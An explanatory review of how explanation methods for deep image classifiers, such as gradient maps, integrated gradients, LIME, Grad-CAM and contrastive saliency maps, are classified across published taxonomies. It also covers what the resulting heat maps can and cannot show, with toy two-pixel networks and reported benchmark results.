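# Classifying methods that explain deep neural networks, and what their images can show

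## From a network's numbers to a picture

A deep neural network is a program that uses a very long calculation to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of that calculation by adjusting the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. The trained network can be very accurate even when its makers can't give a reason for any single answer.

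Researchers have built many explanation methods, each of which computes something much smaller from a trained network, such as a ranking of the inputs, a curve or a short decision tree. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, note that a network can reach high accuracy by relying on artefacts in its data, so in medicine or self-driving cars somebody has to check that it uses the right features. For networks that classify images, the result is usually a picture, most often the original photograph with some regions coloured in.

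### What an image classifier computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Its classifier turns these numbers into ten class scores, also called logits, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction. A trained classifier is a function, so the same pixels always give the same scores.

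The simplest such function is linear. It multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Li and colleagues work through an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. A different set of weights gives "dog" a higher score, 437.9.

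Class scores can be any size and either sign. A last step called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. In another of the lecture's examples, the scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Each probability depends on all the scores, so if the car score rises to 6.1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of cat falls to 0.05. Explaining the cat score is therefore different from explaining the cat probability, and researchers do both. This is why the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) begins with the model and the exact output being explained.

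A neural network chains many small linear steps together. Its unit is the neuron, which, as Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks*, define it, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the total through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone:

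ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the pixels and the class scores are called hidden layers. The activation functions keep the network from being a single linear function. They allow a neuron to be zero for one image and active for another, so a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels.

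Torralba and colleagues distinguish a network's parameters, the weights and biases learned during training, from its activations, the values its neurons take for a particular input. Most explanation methods hold the parameters fixed and examine how the output depends on the input.

One tool for doing so is the gradient. For each input number, it gives the rate at which a class score changes when that number changes very slightly and the others stay the same. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the cat score is the list of weights, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, for every image. In a network with ReLUs, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the given image. It also takes little compute, because one backward pass yields the gradient for every pixel, whereas covering an image patch by patch takes hundreds of runs of the network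 (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*).

### Explaining a finished model

Another way to get an explanation is to build a model that people can read, such as a linear model with a handful of weights or a small decision tree. Bau says such models are readable because simple computations connect inputs directly to outputs, and because the inputs, such as age, weight or heart rate, mean something on their own. An image network has neither property, since its computation is long and a single pixel means almost nothing. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, adds that one prediction may involve millions of multiplications, which no person could follow from start to finish.

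People explain image networks after training, an approach known as post-hoc explanation. The aim is usually modest. Montavon and colleagues want a "functional understanding", a description of how outputs depend on inputs, and leave the inner workings aside. Unlike a readable model, which is its own explanation, a post-hoc explanation is a separate computation about the network and can be wrong about it. Molnar warns against overstating this distinction, since even logistic regression, a standard readable model, needs some work on its coefficients before anyone can interpret them.

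Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular photograph got its score for "boat". A global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as how its output varies on average with one feature across a dataset. Both kinds can take the form of an image. An early paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), includes a global kind, an artificial image generated to represent a whole class, and a local kind, a map highlighting the areas of a given photograph that bear on a given class. The two are easy to confuse, but a map of one boat photograph doesn't show how the network recognizes boats in general, or how it scores any other boat photograph.

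Several schemes for classifying methods build on these distinctions, but whatever the scheme, a local picture comes into being in much the same way.

### Four links and three weak points

The model turns pixels into class scores. A method then assigns a number, called a pixel score, to every pixel of the input. For a colour image, the method may return three numbers per pixel, which Montavon and colleagues suggest summing into one. Software then turns the pixel scores into a heat map. This rendering consists of choosing how to treat negative numbers, scaling and perhaps clipping the values, smoothing them, colouring them and laying them over the photograph. Finally, a person looks at the heat map and forms a belief about the model.

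Writers often use "saliency map" for both the pixel scores and the heat map drawn from them, which hides the step of turning one into the other. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, insist on separating the two, because researchers justify their methods by the properties of the numbers while the user sees only the picture. They give three reasons why an explanation may be hard to understand, each concerning a different step between the network and the viewer.

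A model may use features that a person would not. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found that one heat map highlighted a notch in the image that is not a sign of the disease. They suggest that some makes of camera may have supplied mostly certain kinds of case, which would have made the notch a useful clue in training. If they are right, the heat map correctly showed what the network used, and the problem was in the training data.

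The method may also distort the model. *Feature salience* (2026), a controlled study of this problem, changed features such as lightness in natural images and compared the resulting attributions, the numbers by which a method divides a prediction among the input features. The attributions behaved much the same whether or not the feature was informative for the task. Darkening produced much lower attributions to lightness than brightening did, in every setting and for every method except one. *Feature salience* concludes that high intensity and strong local contrast were the main drivers of the scores, at least for the data, models and methods it tested. The object in a photograph is often also bright and high in contrast, so a method that followed contrast alone would often mark the object and look convincing.

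The third possibility is that the rendering distorts the numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a plain rendering can leave most of the attribution too dark to see, so a viewer mistakes a few bright specks for all of it.

The three faults need different repairs. A network that relies on a notch needs better training data, a method that follows contrast needs replacing, and a misleading rendering only needs redrawing. Yet it is seldom possible to tell from a single heat map which fault is present. Molnar gives an example in *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of the textbook. A well-known network, VGG-16, classified a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two methods based on the gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. A third, Grad-CAM, which works from one of the network's later layers, highlighted only the book. The network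 and the photograph were the same each time, so the disagreement must have come from the methods or the rendering, but this does not show which picture, if any, matches what the network used. Molnar concludes that there is no "ground truth" for such explanations.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a paper on an applied system, warns that a plausible-looking heat map does not necessarily reflect the evidence the network uses. A map that highlights the dog in a photo marks where a person would look, but it takes a separate test to show whether the network's score depended on the dog.

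### What a computation can establish

Strictly speaking, a method establishes only what its formula expresses about the network, input and output it was run on.

In the four-pixel classifier, which pixel matters most to the cat score depends on what "matters most" means. By the gradient, it is the fourth pixel, which has the largest weight, 2.0, so raising it by one raises the score by 2. By the size of the terms in the sum, it is the second pixel, which lowers the score by 115.5 compared with a value of zero, while the fourth adds only 4. Montavon and colleagues make the same point about a network that detects cars. They write that scores based on the gradient show what makes an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car, which is the more basic question.

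Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) generalise this point in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, where they argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function. Just as a mean summarises a dataset in one number, an explanation method summarises a complicated function in a short list of numbers, sometimes using a data distribution and a particular input. Such a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive idea and is clearly related to that idea. Bordt and colleagues think that many popular methods fail this test. Attribution methods are all meant to identify the "important" features, but they give very different results, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea.

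They compare misreading explanations to misusing p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, but people regularly misread a correctly calculated p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. They list similar mistakes with explanations, including taking a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant to the prediction, taking a score of zero on a protected characteristic to mean that a classifier is fair, and reading a model's explanation as a causal fact about the world.

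Bordt and colleagues describe a rival to this narrow standard, an influential view, seldom stated outright, that an explanation should let people understand a model much as they understand a person who gives reasons. Readers can check a statement like "raise this pixel by one and the score rises by 2" by running the network again, but this broader goal, though attractive, gives them no way to tell whether a particular heat map has met it.

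### Two networks with two pixels

An explanation method is easiest to judge on a network whose workings are fully known. Two tiny networks are enough for this. Each takes an image of two pixels, x1 and x2, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and returns one number as its class score.

OR network: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

AND network: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The OR network comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to illustrate a weakness in several explanation methods. It has one hidden neuron, with two weights of −1 and a bias of 1, and its output is 1 minus that neuron's value. The AND network is a single neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. For images made only of black and white pixels, the outputs are as follows.

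| x1 | x2 | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The names come from logic. The OR network outputs 1 if either pixel is white, and the AND network outputs 1 only if both are. The names fit grey pixels less well. The OR output equals the sum of the two pixels, up to a maximum of 1, so two half-grey pixels give 1. The AND output stays at 0 until the sum passes 1 and then rises, so the same two pixels give 0.

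In the last row of the table, both networks output 1 for the same image, (1,1). Either white pixel alone would have been enough for the OR network, but the AND network needed both.

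## The main ways of classifying explanation methods

There are many methods for explaining why both networks output 1 for the image (1,1). In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, Vilone and Longo (2021) found more than 200 articles proposing new ones. The number of surveys that classify the methods has also grown. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) knew of six papers from 2021 alone that contain some form of taxonomy. Schwalbe and Finzel (2024) later published a survey of the surveys, *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*.

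A taxonomy helps someone choose a method if different people would classify a method the same way, and if the methods in each class compute comparable things. Published taxonomies often fail to meet one of these conditions, and sometimes both.

### Four approaches

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found few distinctions that all of them make. The papers separate readable models from post-hoc explanations, and local explanations from global ones. They also separate model-agnostic methods, which work on any kind of model, from model-specific methods, which work only on one kind, such as neural networks. Beyond this, the papers take four different approaches.

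Some authors sort methods by how they get information out of the model. Samek and Müller, for example, distinguish methods that alter the input slightly and watch the output, methods that use the model's internal structure, such as its gradients, and methods that combine explanations from other methods. Speith thinks this approach suits people who want to develop new methods.

Others, such as McDermid and colleagues, sort methods by what they return: a list of feature importances, a set of examples, or a surrogate (a simple model that imitates the complex one). This suits people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) also sorts by result, separately for each type of data. Its categories for images are saliency maps,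 concept attribution (how far a prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes, for instance), prototypes that typify a class, and counterfactuals (similar images that the model classifies differently).

Methods that work the same way can return different kinds of explanation. Altering inputs can produce feature importances or a surrogate model, and other methods derive a surrogate from the original model's structure. Speith concludes that a method needs to be classified both by how it works and by what it returns.

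Conceptual taxonomies describe every method along several separate dimensions, such as whether it is local or global and whether it is model-agnostic or model-specific. Dimensions are easy to add for a particular purpose, which makes this approach a good starting point for work across disciplines. But the list can easily grow too long to give readers an overview, as with the more than 30 dimensions that Sokol and Flach propose.

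Mixed taxonomies start with the usual distinctions and, at the bottom level, list four classes: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. These classes overlap. LIME, a popular method, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results. It belongs in all four classes because it simplifies the model, gives the relevance of features, can produce a picture and explains a single prediction. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because these surveys cover so many methods, but warns readers to treat them with caution. This advice is odd because newcomers are the least likely to notice the overlaps.

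### Four problems and eight explanators

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, begin their classification with the problem a researcher wants to solve. They formally define four such problems. They use "black box" to mean a model whose reasoning people can't follow, whether or not its parameters are visible.

| Problem | What the researcher has | What the researcher wants | Explanators listed |
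|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | A black box and a dataset | A readable model that imitates the whole black box | Trees, rules, feature importance |
| Outcome explanation | A black box and one input | A readable local model, and from it a reason for one prediction | Salient masks, feature importance, rules |
| Inspection | A black box and a dataset | A picture or text showing some property of the black box | Sensitivity analysis, partial dependence, neuron activation, one tree |
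| Transparent design | Training data | A readable model to use instead of a black box | Rules, prototypes, feature importance, one tree |

An explanator is the form an explanation takes. Guidotti and colleagues name eight: decision trees, decision rules, feature importance, salient masks (highlighted parts of an image or text), sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes and neuron activation. They classify each method by its problem and its explanator, then also label it by the kind of black box and the type of data.

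Trees are the most common way of explaining a whole model, accounting for 12 of the 22 methods listed under that problem. All five salient-mask methods explain single outcomes of deep networks, and four of the five work on images. Sensitivity analysis, partial dependence and neuron activation are inspection methods. Inspection shows one property, such as how the output responds to one feature, whereas model explanation supplies a readable substitute for the model.

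Several placements are hard to defend. Integrated gradients divides a class score among the pixels by adding up gradients along the path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the actual photograph. Guidotti and colleagues list it under inspection, as a form of sensitivity analysis, even though they describe it as attributing a network's prediction to its input features. Because it explains one prediction, it seems to belong under outcome explanation, beside Grad-CAM. They may have excluded it because their definition of outcome explanation requires a readable local model that imitates the network, which integrated gradients doesn't build. But Grad-CAM doesn't build one either, so a strict reading would move it to inspection too. Guidotti and colleagues come close to conceding the overlap when they describe another method in the sensitivity group, which computes an "explanation vector"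 for one prediction, as "an inspection for outcome explanation".

Guidotti and colleagues also place TreeView, which approximates a deep network with a surrogate tree, under inspection rather than with the twelve other trees that imitate models. Their transparent design category is meant for methods that train a readable model from the start, but it includes a technique from game theory that explains individual predictions of any existing model. It also includes a method that reconstructs images from a trained network's internal values, although they say this is mainly image reconstruction.

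In the journal version of August 2018, Guidotti and colleagues renamed neuron activation "activation maximization", but their description still covers two computations. These are recording which neurons respond strongly to a given image, and searching for an image that makes a given neuron respond strongly. Activation maximisation usually means the second. The journal version also describes a salient mask as a visual representation of feature importance, so the only difference between these two of the eight explanators can be how the result is drawn.

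Members of the same group did not apply their own labels consistently. In 2018 they classified Trepan, a 1996 method that grows a decision tree from a neural network's answers, as working on any black box, because it uses only inputs and outputs. In their 2021 survey, Bodria and colleagues label Trepan model-specific, and they label layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) model-agnostic, although it passes the class score backwards through a network's layers.

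### Two schemes made for neural networks

A taxonomy that covers only neural networks can be simpler. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider only pictures of what convolutional networks have learned. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.) They use three classes:

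- Input modification methods change the image and measure how the output or an inner layer responds. The main example is occlusion, which covers part of the image with a grey square. These methods treat the network as a black box.
- Deconvolutional methods start from a neuron or class score and work back through the layers, computing how much each unit contributed, until they reach the pixels.
- Input reconstruction methods produce a new image that either activates a chosen neuron strongly or causes the same activations as a given photograph.

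Grün and colleagues classify methods by their goals as well as their algorithms, which helps distinguish the two kinds of picture in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Both come from gradients, so a scheme based only on the algorithm could easily group them together. Grün and colleagues put the map of a single photograph under deconvolution and the artificial image of a class under input reconstruction.

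The deconvolutional class is less satisfactory. It contains gradient maps, guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative values on the way back), LRP and class activation maps. Grün and colleagues argue that these methods differ mainly in how they pass values back through ReLU and convolutional layers. That describes most of the algorithms fairly well, but their scores mean different things. Montavon and colleagues show that if each pixel's score is its squared gradient, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes near the image. LRP scores add up to the output itself, so the two kinds of heat map aren't directly comparable. Class activation maps don't fit even the description of the algorithms, because they are weighted sums of the maps in a late layer and aren't propagated back to the pixels.

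Montavon and colleagues divide the field by what a researcher is asking, and they distinguish two words that most people use interchangeably. An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as the class "boat", into something people can make sense of, such as an image. An explanation is the collection of features that contributed to a decision about a given example. Activation maximisation gives an interpretation, and a heat map of a boat photograph is meant to give an explanation.

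They also show why one can't simply turn an interpretation into an explanation by making it more local. Suppose that the search for an ideal boat image carries a penalty for straying from a particular photograph x₀:

penalty = η · ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x is the image being constructed, and η sets how heavily the distance counts. As η grows, the search stays closer to x₀, until it returns the photograph itself and the researcher learns nothing about boats. The researcher then has to ask which features of this photograph make it representative of boats, not what a good boat looks like.

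Sensitivity analysis, one of the methods in the tutorial, doesn't fit this distinction. Montavon and colleagues discuss it under the heading of explaining decisions, but they say its scores explain only a variation in the output. Partial dependence also has no obvious place in the two-way division, because it concerns neither a single decision nor an ideal example. Some schemes from 2025 and 2026 sort methods entirely by the question each one answers and the assumptions behind it.

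### An audit of ten taxonomies

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten taxonomies, including that of Guidotti and colleagues, and judged each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

The inconsistencies mostly come from treating answers to different questions as alternatives. For example, Guidotti and colleagues list inspection and outcome explanation as separate categories, but a gradient map fits both because it explains an outcome by inspecting a black box. This accounts for the trouble with integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues list examples, attribution, hidden semantics and rules as four types of explanation, but hidden semantics is a part of the model that someone wants to explain, and rules are a form the explanation might take.

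A scheme is redundant when one label determines another. Molnar classifies methods by whether they are model-agnostic and whether they are post-hoc, but every model-agnostic method is post-hoc, because an explanation can be built only into certain kinds of model. A scheme can also be incomplete. Atanasova and colleagues have classes for gradients, perturbation and simplification, but none for methods that read off attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks.

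Søgaard also objects to the term "post-hoc", which nearly everyone uses. For a local method it means after a prediction, and for a global method it means after training. It can also be unclear whether a method is post-hoc. For example, a probing classifier is a small model that tests what information a network's hidden layers contain, and researchers may train it together with the network during the last round of training. This objection seems weaker than the others, because most methods that produce heat maps run on a finished network and are clearly post-hoc.

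The audit found that the surveys disagreed about four of the six methods that more than one of them had classified. Six is a small number, but the audit compared the surveys on only two distinctions, local against global and built-in against post-hoc, which are among the few that most surveys share. For instance, most of the surveys call LIME local, while one calls it both local and global.

Speith found similar disagreements over other labels. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory, both divide a prediction among its input features, as integrated gradients does. The table shows how three schemes classify them, with LIME and LRP for comparison. A dash means the scheme gives no label.

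| Method | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based | Uses model structure | Visual |
| LIME | Perturbation-based | Surrogate | Mixed |
| SHAP | Perturbation-based | – | Numerical |
| LRP | – | Uses model structure | Visual |

McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT perturbs the input and integrated gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the reverse. Both methods compare the input with a reference, which resembles perturbing it, and both use the network's structure by passing information back through it. Either method can therefore be classified as perturbing the input or as using the network's structure, and the two groups seem to have focused on different parts of the same procedure.

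Speith proposes solving the wider problem by combining the approaches. The combined taxonomy keeps the separate dimensions of the conceptual approach and adds one for how a method works and one for what it returns. It also allows several values on a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature importances. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could then have both labels, but a reader still couldn't tell from them whether the numbers describe a class score or its rate of change.

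### Local or global, forward or backward

Søgaard proposes replacing the ten taxonomies with one that has two axes and strict definitions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data by minimising error, as a surrogate tree does, and local if it fits no parameters. It is backward if it sends gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and forward if it only runs the network in the usual direction.

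Gradient maps, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are local and backward. Methods that use attention weights are local and forward, and training a simple model on a network's outputs is global and forward. Global and backward methods use training signals to change or extend the network's parameters. Søgaard argues that because the four classes don't overlap, a method in one can't be mathematically equivalent to a method in another, which narrows the search for equivalent methods.

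This differs from the usual meaning of "global". Most people would call a partial dependence curve global because it averages a model's output over a whole dataset. But it fits no parameters, so under Søgaard's definition it is a local method with its results averaged. Søgaard accepts this kind of classification and holds that averaging can make any local method describe a model as a whole. Activation maximisation is harder to classify because it fits an image by optimisation, which suggests that it is global, but can do so without a sample of data.

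Søgaard concludes from the definitions that only global methods can be unfaithful. A global method fits an imitation of the model, and Søgaard calls the method faithful if the imitation has zero error. A local method only reads off a quantity, which people can misinterpret, but the method can't be unfaithful because it doesn't imitate the model.

The OR network gives some support to this. At (1,1) the pixels sum to 2, well past the point at which the output stops rising, so a slight change to either pixel has no effect and both gradients are zero. These gradients are correct, but concluding from them that the pixels don't matter is a misreading, because turning both pixels black takes the output from 1 to 0. Bordt and colleagues include this in their list of misreadings.

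LIME causes more difficulty. Søgaard lists it as local, yet it fits a simple model to the network's outputs, and Søgaard's own examples of fitting include a linear approximation. Applied to the OR network's four black-and-white images, with every image counting equally, the best linear fit is

0.25 + 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2

The imitation gives 1.25 for (1,1), where the network's output is 1, and 0.25 for (0,0), where the output is 0. It is off by 0.25 on all four images, so it is unfaithful in Søgaard's sense. Either LIME is a global method, contrary to the listing, or some local methods can be unfaithful. LIME makes up its own sample around one input, whereas global methods typically need a representative sample of real data, but this difference doesn't make LIME local under the formal definition, which mentions only the fitting.

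Even where the definitions clearly apply, the conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "faithful". A procedure that runs a network, ignores the result and returns the brightness of each pixel would fit nothing, so it would count as local and couldn't be unfaithful. Most researchers use the word for how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, and by that standard the procedure would be useless. The example is plausible, given what *Feature salience* found about intensity and contrast. Søgaard is right that a correctly computed gradient is not false, but researchers can still test whether a method's numbers depend on the network in the way its users assume.

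### Whether the output format should count

The schemes disagree most sharply about pictures. Vilone and Longo classify methods by five criteria: whether the explanation is local or global, at what stage the method produces it, the type of problem, the type of input data, and the output format. They organise their survey by output format, distinguishing numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations. They present this criterion as new, although a 2019 taxonomy by Carvalho and colleagues had included the form of the results.

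Their reasons are practical. People who build a system want to see its logic accurately, and rules can present that logic compactly. Members of the public prefer a story about which features contributed most, for example that an image shows a penguin because the animal is black and white and has a beak. A picture or a sentence can convey such a story. Numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand. Someone who knows the audience can therefore pick a format and then look for a method that produces it. The evidence about audiences is thin, however. Vilone and Longo cite a conference paper from 1989 for the contrast between system builders and the public.

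Søgaard holds that an explanation's format is independent of the method and that a taxonomy should leave it out. LIME alone can produce coefficients, rules, visualisations or statistics over many examples. Montavon and colleagues similarly note that a researcher can draw attributions as a pie chart or histogram when there are few inputs, or as a heat map when the inputs are pixels.

Vilone and Longo's own classification supports this. Their examples of numerical explanations include bar plots and surface charts, which are pictures. They call SHAP numerical and integrated gradients visual, though both give one number to each input feature. They also list SHAP as a method for image data, where its numbers could just as well be shown as a heat map. The label seems to depend on how a method's inventors chose to present their results. The visual class also groups explanations that have little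 in common, so for neural networks Vilone and Longo have to divide it again into salient masks, scatter plots and a miscellaneous group.

Søgaard therefore has the better case about what a method computes. But somebody who has to show an explanation to a doctor or a customer still needs to choose a format, so Speith keeps format as a separate dimension. Numbers may not suit a layperson, and text takes time to read, which is a drawback when a decision is urgent. Recording the format separately is harmless as long as nobody takes "visual" to describe the calculation.

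The explanation method limits the choice of format. A user can colour pixel scores, list them or add them up by region. But activation maximisation on an image classifier produces an image directly, without a shorter list of scores that a user could plot in a bar chart.

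## Placing a method by the question it answers

Labels such as "gradient-based" or "visual" don't tell a user what a method's numbers mean. It is more useful to write down the question that the numbers answer, which takes four steps:

1. Name what the method explains. It may be a neuron, a class score, a probability, the difference between two class scores, or the whole model.
2. Say which inputs it covers. It may cover one photograph, altered copies of it, a dataset, or any image that a search can construct.
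3. Say what it compares them with, such as a slightly changed photograph, a black image or a rival class.
4. Say what form the answer takes before anyone draws it, such as one number per pixel, a curve or a tree.

A gradient map of a boat photograph shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the boat score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Partial dependence resets one feature in every row of a dataset and shows how the model's output changes as a curve.

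The first step, identifying which output is being explained, is easy to get wrong. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that integrated gradients was proposed for probabilities, but people often apply it to class scores because PyTorch models usually stop before softmax. Two people who report integrated gradients for the same photograph may therefore have explained different outputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* deliberately uses the class score for activation maximisation, because a search could raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

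The third step can use real images for comparison instead of an artificial one. *DiffCAM* (2025) compares a photograph with a chosen group of real examples, which may belong to the same class.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies methods that remove parts of the input in finer detail. It groups 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion and the image version of LIME are closely related because both replace parts of an image with a fixed value and examine one prediction. Occlusion reports the effect of removing one part alone, while LIME fits an additive model to many combinations of removals.

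### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu?

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify heat maps by what the user wants to know. One axis, the reference frame, separates "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" The other, granularity, runs from a single class, such as husky, to a group of classes, such as dog. The axes can be combined, as in "why husky and not other dogs?" Fur texture might help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. A heat map that highlights fur could therefore answer one question well and the other poorly, and the viewer can't tell from the picture which question it answers.

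For example, suppose a classifier with linear scores is given an image of two white pixels. Compared with a black image, the first pixel adds 3 to both the husky and shih-tzu scores. The second adds 1 to the husky score and nothing to the shih-tzu score.

| Question | Output explained | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | Husky score | 3 | 1 |
| Why shih-tzu? | Shih-tzu score | 3 | 0 |
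| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Husky score minus shih-tzu score | 0 | 1 |
| Why dog? | Sum of the two scores | 6 | 1 |

The map for husky alone mainly highlights the first pixel, which does not make the classifier prefer husky, while the map for husky against shih-tzu highlights only the second pixel. Subtracting one row from another is valid for any method that satisfies linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ask for this property in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

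Wang and Wang have a stronger argument against relying on single-class maps. Suppose the classifier is changed so that the first pixel adds 5 more to every class score. Both scores rise by 5, so the probabilities don't change, and husky stays at 0.73 if there are only two classes. The husky attributions change from (3, 1) to (8, 1), while the attributions for the difference between the two scores are still (0, 1). The single-class map correctly explains the husky score, but part of that score doesn't affect the classification.

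When there are many classes, Wang and Wang subtract a weighted average of the other classes' attributions from the target class's attribution, giving the highest-scoring classes the most weight. They prove that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the probability instead of the class score. Switching the output from score to probability therefore changes the question from "why husky?" to "why husky and not the other likely classes?"

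Subtracting one finished heat map from another doesn't always work. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains why for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each feature map (a grid of activations) in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU. Suppose the total at one location is −1 for husky and −4 for shih-tzu. ReLU turns both into 0, so subtracting the finished maps gives 0. Subtracting before the ReLU gives 3, which correctly marks the location as favouring husky over shih-tzu.

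Finer-CAM therefore computes the gradient of the difference between the scores. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, ordinary Grad-CAM gave nearly identical maps for that bird and for the similar grandala, both centred on the blue body. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings, where the two species differ in colour. By default, though, it subtracts only 0.6 of the similar class's score. In the two-pixel example, this gives (1.2, 1), so the shared pixel is still brighter. It becomes dimmer than the other pixel only when the subtracted fraction exceeds two-thirds, so anyone presenting such a map needs to state the fraction.

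Comparing a class with a group raises a similar problem. For methods without a ready-made contrastive version, Elisha and colleagues answer "why sports car and not other cars?" by subtracting the sum of the other cars' scores from the sports car score. One of their car groups has ten classes, so a wheel that adds 1 to all ten scores receives 1 − 9 = −8, as though it were strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would give 0, which seems a better answer.

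### Does matching the question matter?

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with a network that classifies birds. They used photographs for which the network gave its second most likely class a probability above 10%. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two classes looked much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary.

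They then kept only the pixels with positive scores for the second choice and blurred the rest. The second choice's average share of the probability, counting only the top two classes, rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the contrastive one. Filling the removed pixels with zeros or an average colour gave almost the same figures. The gap between the maps is large enough to matter to someone investigating why a network confused two birds, although a contrastive map ought to do better on a measure of contrast.

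Elisha and colleagues ran a broader comparison of ten methods on four architectures (two convolutional networks and two transformers) and three datasets (ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC). They applied five methods to each type of network, with one method in both sets, so there were nine distinct methods. For each map, they blackened the highest-scoring pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and recorded how the probabilities changed. Four new measures cover the different kinds of question. These are the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, rounded to one decimal place, where higher is better:

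| Method | Class against class | Class against its group | Group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

IIA, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four measures for every network and dataset. Integrated gradients came last in every comparison on convolutional networks. Three of the four people who wrote the paper also helped devise IIA, so an independent replication would be valuable.

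The ranking also depends on the measure. Integrated gradients did better than SHAP on deletion, an older test of single-class maps, which reverses their order in the table. IIA came only third on CDROP, an earlier contrastive measure, and Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. They have other objections to CDROP, including its reliance on a threshold, but IIA's third place is evidence against CDROP only if IIA is already known to be better.

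Scores are comparable only within a column, because the columns use different formulas. The group measure averages a fall in probability over at least five classes, while the class-against-class measure records the gap that remains between two classes, including any lead that one had at the start. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explaining a group is easier than explaining a fine distinction.

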